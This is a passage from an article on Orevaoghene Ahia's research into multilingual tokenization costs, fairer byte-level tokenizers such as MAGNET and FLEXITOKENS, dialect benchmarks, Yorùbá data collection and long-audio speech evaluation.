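The statistics have two further weaknesses. Ahia and colleagues mark every correlation in the table as significant at the 5% level. Their cost charts show 13 to 15 languages per task, and with so few data points a correlation normally has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant. The markings make sense only if the team counted several results for each language. The XLSUM and CrossSum scores measure how much a summary overlaps with a reference text, and such scores are hard to compare between languages.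 The team left out such comparisons when they studied in-context examples. The evidence for higher prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence for worse results.

### Proposals for fairer pricing

Ahia and colleagues asked companies to be open about their models' flaws in other languages, since many customers do not know that using their own language will cost more. They also suggested several ways to change the prices, each with difficulties.

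A company could set prices by language or region, taking into account how well its model performs in each. But a regional price would not help speakers who live elsewhere, and a price per language would require the company to identify the language of every request, including requests that mix several. Processing more tokens also costs the company more, so it would have to absorb the extra cost or charge other customers more.

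Google already charged by the character for its PaLM 2 model. Ahia and colleagues wanted further analysis before calling this fair, because languages differ in how many characters they need for the same content. Petrov and colleagues found that even models that read text as characters or bytes had more than fourfold gaps between some pairs of languages. A third option was to rent computing by the hour, as the AI company Hugging Face allowed, but this would probably preserve much of the gap because longer token sequences take longer to process.

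Customers could also switch to open models, but many had licences that ruled out commercial use, and running a large model requires expensive hardware and expertise. The remaining option was to improve the tokenizers themselves, which Ahia tried the following year with a method called MAGNET.

Ahia's recorded views on AI policy concern access and fairness. The paper's ethics statement argues that language technology should be accessible to people whatever language they speak. She lists learning representations "fairly across languages" as a research interest in *Orevaoghene Ahia*, a profile for conference recordings.

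### How far the gap has narrowed

In 2024, OpenAI introduced a new tokenizer with a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, twice as many as the one Ahia and colleagues tested. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both use it. Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, compared the two on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but the tokenizers and texts are public, so anyone can check the counts. The table gives the number of tokens relative to English:

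| Language | GPT-3.5's tokenizer | GPT-4o's tokenizer |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 2.72 | 1.19 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 6.11 | 1.69 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| Igbo | 2.70 | 1.75 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 2.16 | 2.13 |

The first column suggests that "up to five times" understated the original problem for some languages, probably in part because Ahia and colleagues compared the other scripts with the Latin-script languages as a group, most of which need more tokens than English. Their averages also hid large differences within a script, such as Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet but needed more tokens than Arabic.

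The second column shows great progress for the large languages of India and much less for African ones. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found a similar pattern in 120 short texts about fixing Python programs. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, Tamil 2.09 times and Yoruba 2.37 times. They suggest that the marks above and below Yoruba letters partly explain its high count. Speakers checked the Bengali and Hindi texts, but the Tamil and Yoruba ones were machine translations that received only a basic inspection. With two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B, Bengali needed about 4.5 times as many tokens as English.

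Somide compared 11 tokenizers on African languages. With Llama 3.1, Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, needed on average 9.3 times as many tokens per word as English. With its successor, Llama 4, they needed 3.2 times as many, after Meta had enlarged the vocabulary and trained on ten times as much multilingual text. With Google's Gemma 4, the figure was 2.7. The properties of a script may explain some of the gap with English, as Ahia and colleagues concluded, but developers can remove most of it by giving the script enough tokens in the vocabulary.

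Somide's ratios are not directly comparable with the others because they count tokens per word. For Nigerian Pidgin, whose words are mostly close to English ones, Somide found a ratio of only 1.03 in news text, while Câmara found 2.13 in the Declaration. Part of the difference comes from the choice of text, but a per-word ratio also leaves out the extra words a language may need to express the same content. It can also overstate the difference for a language like Zulu, which packs more meaning into each word. Zulu's ratio with GPT-4o's tokenizer is 2.26 per word but 1.62 for equal content. Ahia and colleagues' method of counting tokens per sentence is therefore the better guide to cost.

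Longer contexts have largely solved the problem of fitting examples into the prompt. GPT-4o accepts 128,000 tokens, which by Câmara's ratio hold as much text in Amharic as about 19,000 tokens do in English. That is more than four times what ChatGPT could accept in English in 2023. Less text still fits in these languages than in English, which matters for long documents and conversations. Roy and colleagues estimate that the same window holds the equivalent of 82,000 English tokens in Bengali and 54,000 in Yoruba. Customers also still pay for every example they include.

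Lower prices reduce everyone's bill without changing the ratio between languages. Somide estimated the annual cost of an assistant that answers a million queries a month, each with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output. With GPT-5, it would cost about $183,000 in English and $1.35 million in Amharic. With Gemma 4, which is cheaper per token and splits Amharic into fewer tokens, it would cost about $20,000 in English and $50,000 in Amharic. An Amharic service on Gemma 4 is therefore cheaper than an English one on GPT-5, though it may not be as good. Exchange rates can cancel such savings. By Somide's figures, the dollar rose from 900 naira in January 2024 to about 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian customer would pay 51% more in naira for the same service.

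Researchers still disagree on whether models answer less accurately in languages that need more tokens. Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax*, tested ten models on exam-style questions in 16 African languages and found that accuracy was lower in languages with more tokens per word, for every model and subject. Accuracy varied less between languages for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Somide compared token counts with GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages and found almost no correlation (0.04 by Pearson's measure and −0.12 by Spearman's), though 15 languages may be too few to detect a moderate one.

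Token counts alone are a poor guide to how well a model handles a language. GPT-4o averaged 59% in Amharic, which has by far the highest token count of the 15 languages, and only 37% in Wolof, which has one of the lowest. Somide attributes the difference to the amount of training text in each language. A better tokenizer would make Wolof cheaper to use, but it would not add to that text.

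## Fairer tokenizers, dialects and speech, 2024 to 2026

After measuring the gap in token counts, Ahia tried to close it. A model that reads bytes directly needs no separate tokenizer, but it can still be unfair because UTF-8 gives some scripts much longer sequences than others. Long sequences also take a lot of computing. An earlier method, Dynamic Token Pooling, shortens them with a boundary predictor, a small network inside the model that predicts where each segment of text ends. It uses the same target compression rate (the average number of bytes per segment) for every language, so Telugu still ends up with far more segments than English.

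### MAGNET

Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *MAGNET*, gave each script its own boundary predictor and its own compression rate. The paper appeared at the main NeurIPS conference. The model works as follows:

1. Text enters as bytes, with a tag for its script. Two Transformer layers turn each byte into a vector, hₜ, that also reflects the bytes before it.
2. The boundary predictor for that script estimates the probability that a segment ends at byte t. The model then draws a yes-or-no decision from this probability, in a way that still lets training adjust the predictor.
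3. The model averages the vectors within each segment. Ten more layers process these averages instead of the individual bytes, which is where the method saves time.
4. The model copies each segment's result back to its byte positions, adds the vectors from the first step, and uses two final layers to predict the next byte.

The probability in the second step is

p(boundary at t) = σ(MLP(hₜ))

where MLP is a two-layer network that outputs one number and σ squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1.

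Left to itself, the predictor would mark every byte as a boundary. Training therefore adds a penalty, which is smallest when the share of bytes marked as boundaries is close to a chosen value, the prior. Ahia and colleagues set the prior for each script by a simple rule:

prior = 1 / (average number of bytes per word)

They measured this average in one language per group and found about 5 bytes per word in English, 10 in Russian and 20 in Telugu, so the priors are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05.

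In the paper's example, the English sentence "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to Luna." takes 43 bytes and its Telugu equivalent takes 148, though both have seven words. At a uniform compression rate of 5, the English sentence becomes about 9 segments and the Telugu about 30. At a rate of 5 for English and 20 for Telugu, they become about 9 and 7.

The team trained small models, with 126 million parameters, on nine languages: English, Spanish and French; Russian, Ukrainian and Belarusian; and Hindi, Bengali and Telugu. The last three use different scripts but shared one "Indic" predictor, so MAGNET did not strictly have one predictor per script. On parallel sentences, it cut the number of segments in the Indic languages to nearly a fifth of what Dynamic Token Pooling or BPE produced. A BPE vocabulary of 250,000 entries left a pronounced gap, even with extra weight on the smaller languages.

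To show whether the models still perform well, the table gives their average accuracy on four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), recognizing paraphrases (PAWS-X), identifying topics (SIB-200) and answering questions about a passage (XQUAD). The numbers after MAGNET are the target compression rates for Latin, Cyrillic and Indic text.

| Model | XNLI | PAWS-X | SIB-200 | XQUAD |
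|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes, no compression | 68.68 | 82.18 | 71.05 | 44.62 |
| Dynamic Token Pooling, rate 5 | 68.16 | 81.29 | 69.17 | 43.31 |
| MAGNET (1, 2, 4) | 68.74 | 83.30 | 71.02 | 44.61 |
| MAGNET (3, 6, 12) | 68.35 | 85.41 | 71.43 | 43.72 |
| MAGNET (5, 10, 20) | 67.50 | 80.44 | 71.13 | 41.06 |

The paper's main comparison uses the best MAGNET setting for each task, which gives 68.74 on XNLI, 85.41 on PAWS-X and 44.61 on XQUAD. By that measure MAGNET matches or beats the byte-level model while running faster. But the XNLI and XQUAD scores come from the mildest setting, which leaves English uncompressed and makes each segment roughly one character long. The word-level setting in the last row, the one that follows from the rule above, loses more than three points on XQUAD. (Its XNLI score is uncertain, since a figure in the paper gives 67.96.)

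The three-point gain on PAWS-X, which covers only English, French and Spanish, may be due to chance. Ahia and colleagues also trained models at (5, 10, 13) and (5, 10, 15), which compress those three languages exactly as much as (5, 10, 20) does. These two models scored 79.85 and 84.79 on PAWS-X, a difference larger than the gain.

Compression also hurts performance most in the languages that MAGNET was meant to help. As compression increased, performance in the Indic languages fell by about 5% on average, while moderate compression made little or no difference in the Latin and Cyrillic ones. On XNLI, Telugu scored 67.19 with plain bytes and 64.73 at the word-level setting. Equal token counts therefore do not guarantee equal quality. Ahia and colleagues answer that users can choose the balance they prefer between compression and performance. That is reasonable, but Telugu speakers give up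 more performance for compression than English speakers do.

The rule for the prior relies on spaces between words, which Chinese and Japanese do not use. The authors suggest using another measure for such languages. They also assume that each text uses a single script, which rules out, for example, a Hindi message with English words in Latin letters. They warn that the method may not suit Semitic languages, which form words by inserting vowels into consonant roots. These languages include Amharic, which had the highest token count in Câmara's comparison.

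### Other approaches to tokenization

Ahia was also the fourth of five authors on *MYTE* (Limisiewicz, Blevins and colleagues, 2024), which changes the byte codes instead of the model. *MYTE* assigns codes to morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "walk" and "ed". The researchers ran segmentation software on Wikipedia text in 99 languages and kept 4,096 morphemes from each, regardless of the size of its Wikipedia. To make room for the new codes, they wrote each capital letter as a marker plus the lowercase letter, which freed the bytes that UTF-8 reserves for capitals.

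The new encoding, MYTE, shortened text in all 99 languages, by amounts ranging from 1% for Vietnamese and Chinese to almost 70% for Burmese. Under UTF-8, the worst-affected language needed 3.5 times as many bytes as English, and MYTE reduced the worst ratio to 1.7. Scripts that the team had left out did not benefit. Text in Santali, written in the Ol Chiki script, became no shorter, and because English text did, Santali's ratio to English rose from 2.80 to 3.35.

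Limisiewicz and colleagues also trained a model on the new codes and compared it with ByT5, which reads ordinary bytes. In low-resource languages, their model was faster and did better at question answering (75.3 against 73.2), but worse at turning requests into formal commands (19.6 against 25.1). The two models scored similarly on translation and named entity recognition.

Owodunni, Ahia and Kumar (2025), in *FLEXITOKENS*, removed two of MAGNET's restrictions. When Ahia and colleagues trained MAGNET further on a new task, its boundaries hardly moved, because the penalty kept pulling them towards the original rate. The new method allows a range of rates:

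penalty = max(share − upper limit, 0) + max(lower limit − share, 0)

Here "share" is the proportion of bytes marked as boundaries, and the penalty is zero between the limits. Each language's upper limit depends on how many bytes it needs, compared with English, to write the same sentences, so the method no longer requires spaces between words. If the wrestling sentence were typical, an upper limit of one boundary per three bytes in English would allow about 14 segments in both English and Telugu. One predictor handles all scripts, so the model does not need a script tag either.

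With the larger of their two models, at 388 million parameters, the COMET score for English-to-Hindi translation rose from 49.98 with BPE to 61.46. The abstract gives the largest gain on any task as 10 points, but the body of the paper reports gains of up to 21 points in translation. For Urdu, whose script was absent from the training data, BPE needed about six times as many tokens.

Much of the advantage over BPE seems to come simply from working with bytes. A simpler byte model that pools a fixed number of bytes at a time scored 58.56 on Hindi translation, and it slightly outscored FLEXITOKENS on named entity recognition, 66.79 to 66.55. Flexible boundaries made a clearer difference in translation into Russian, raising the score from 54.28 to 62.88.

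Ahia was the third-listed author of *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how much existing models depend on their tokenizers. A BPE tokenizer always splits a given word in the same way, although its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. The researchers split text at random into smaller pieces and gave it to three models without retraining them. Across 20 benchmarks, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%. Splitting the text into single characters lowered these figures to 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%.

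Unusual splits sometimes improved accuracy. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. They traced the models' ability to handle unusual splits to instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to answer requests. Models that had not gone through this stage recognized the oddly split words but replied with garbled text.

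These results suggest that heavy splitting does only modest direct harm to a strong model's answers, a point that is disputed. This fits Somide's view that the amount of training text explains more of the difference between languages. However, the evidence is indirect because the benchmarks are in English, the language these models know best. A model may be much less able to piece together fragments of a language it has rarely seen. Users also still pay for the extra tokens, even if the model handles them well.

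### Dialects and language varieties

The Pidgin research had already shown that a model can handle varieties that share a language name very differently. Faisal, Ahia and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with *DIALECTBENCH*, which combines existing datasets for 10 text tasks and 281 language varieties. They found substantial performance gaps between standard and non-standard varieties. Because the benchmark reuses earlier datasets, it can test a variety only on tasks that already had data for it.

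Ahia led a project to collect new data for Yorùbá, which has roughly 47 million speakers. In *Voices Unheard*, Ahia, Aremu and colleagues (2024) describe travelling to communities where people speak regional dialects and working with native speakers to gather text and recordings. The resulting corpus, YORÙLECT, covers four regional dialects and three subject areas. It is parallel, so researchers can compare dialects on the same content.

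The team tested systems on text translation, speech recognition and speech-to-text translation. The systems did substantially worse on the other dialects than on standard Yorùbá in all three tasks. Further training on dialect data narrowed the gap, which suggests that a shortage of such data causes at least part of it.

In *Extracting Lexical Features from Dialects via Interpretable Dialect Classifiers* (2024), Xie, Ahia and colleagues studied what distinguishes one dialect from another. They trained models to tell apart dialects of Mandarin, Italian and Low Saxon, then identified the words the models relied on.

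*IDIOLEX* (Kantharuban, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), on which Ahia is the fourth of eight authors, replaced fixed dialect labels with a continuous measure of how similar two sentences are in style and dialect, regardless of meaning. The researchers trained the model on posts from regional Reddit forums, assuming that sentences from the same comment are most alike in style, followed by those from the same author, the same forum, and finally different forums. A language model also labelled part of the data for grammatical features taken from textbooks on Arabic and Spanish dialects.

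For Spanish, the best versions identified dialects with an F1 score of 0.85, against 0.82 for the winner of an earlier competition. For Arabic, where the task was to tell apart 25 city dialects and the standard language, the best version scored 0.66, just below the 0.67 of a system designed by hand for that dataset. It needed further training on the dataset to reach that score, and scored 0.43 when the team trained just a final classification layer.

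The team also used the measure to train language models to write in Arabic dialects. This raised Llama 3.1's score for translation into Moroccan Arabic from 22.0 to 27.0 on ChrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. With Allam, a model built for Arabic and English, translation quality fell slightly for Syrian and Saudi Arabic, although Kantharuban and colleagues report that it held steady or improved throughout. The team did not ask speakers whether they want a model to write in their dialect, and notes that some may find it inauthentic. Ahia's earlier survey of creole speakers is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

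*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024), with Ahia as the fifth of nine authors, studied how models can decline to answer when they lack knowledge in a given language. Existing methods for this performed up to 20.5% worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The team had the model propose an answer, comment on it in several related languages and use those comments to decide whether to abstain. This improved results in low-resource languages by up to 9.2%.

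### Long recordings and music

Speech, already part of the Yorùbá project, became a larger part of Ahia's research from 2025. In *BLAB*, Ahia, Bartelds and colleagues (2025) argue that models that understand speech can make language technology accessible to more people. Most tests of such models used clips of 30 seconds or less, so the team collected over 833 hours of recordings, averaging 51 minutes each. They wrote questions about when things happen, how long they last, how many people speak and what emotions the speakers express.

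The models did very badly at finding when something happens. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, had the best average F1 score, about 3 out of 100. One of the three tasks behind this average required a timestamp for every word in recordings of about 10,200 words, but the model's output limit allowed only about 261 timestamps, so even perfect ones would have scored about 5.

The task of locating names is better evidence of the effect of length, because each recording contained only 46 names on average. The same model scored 2.97 on the long recordings and 45.49 on clips of up to 30 seconds. Length was clearly a serious obstacle for models from early 2025, though these scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

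In *BASS* (2026), joint first authors Min Jang and Ahia and their colleagues tested 14 models on 2,658 questions about music. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 26.54 out of 100. The leading models did best at transcribing lyrics and worst at questions about collaborations between artists, such as how many people sing in a chorus. Jang, Ahia and colleagues conclude that the models use their knowledge of language well but have a limited grasp of musical structure and voices.

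In *Encode Once, Decode Never*, An, Keung and colleagues (2026) proposed a solution to the timing problem in speech and other sounds. Ahia is the fourth of five authors. An audio model normally writes out times as text, and a single pair such as "[2.39, 7.11]" takes seven to ten tokens. But the model has already divided the recording into 40-millisecond frames, or 750 frames for a 30-second clip. The team added a small component that estimates how likely the event is to occur in each frame, for all frames at once, and reads the time from the most likely frame.

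This was more than 50 times faster than writing out the times, and usually at least as accurate. On recordings longer than any in the training data, accuracy stayed above 85%, while the accuracy of models that wrote out times fell to almost zero. The method requires the number of events to look for, and the model must estimate that number separately if the transcript does not supply it.

*IDIOLEX*, from April 2026, lists Ahia at the University of Washington. Ahia's undated home page describes her as a doctoral student there.
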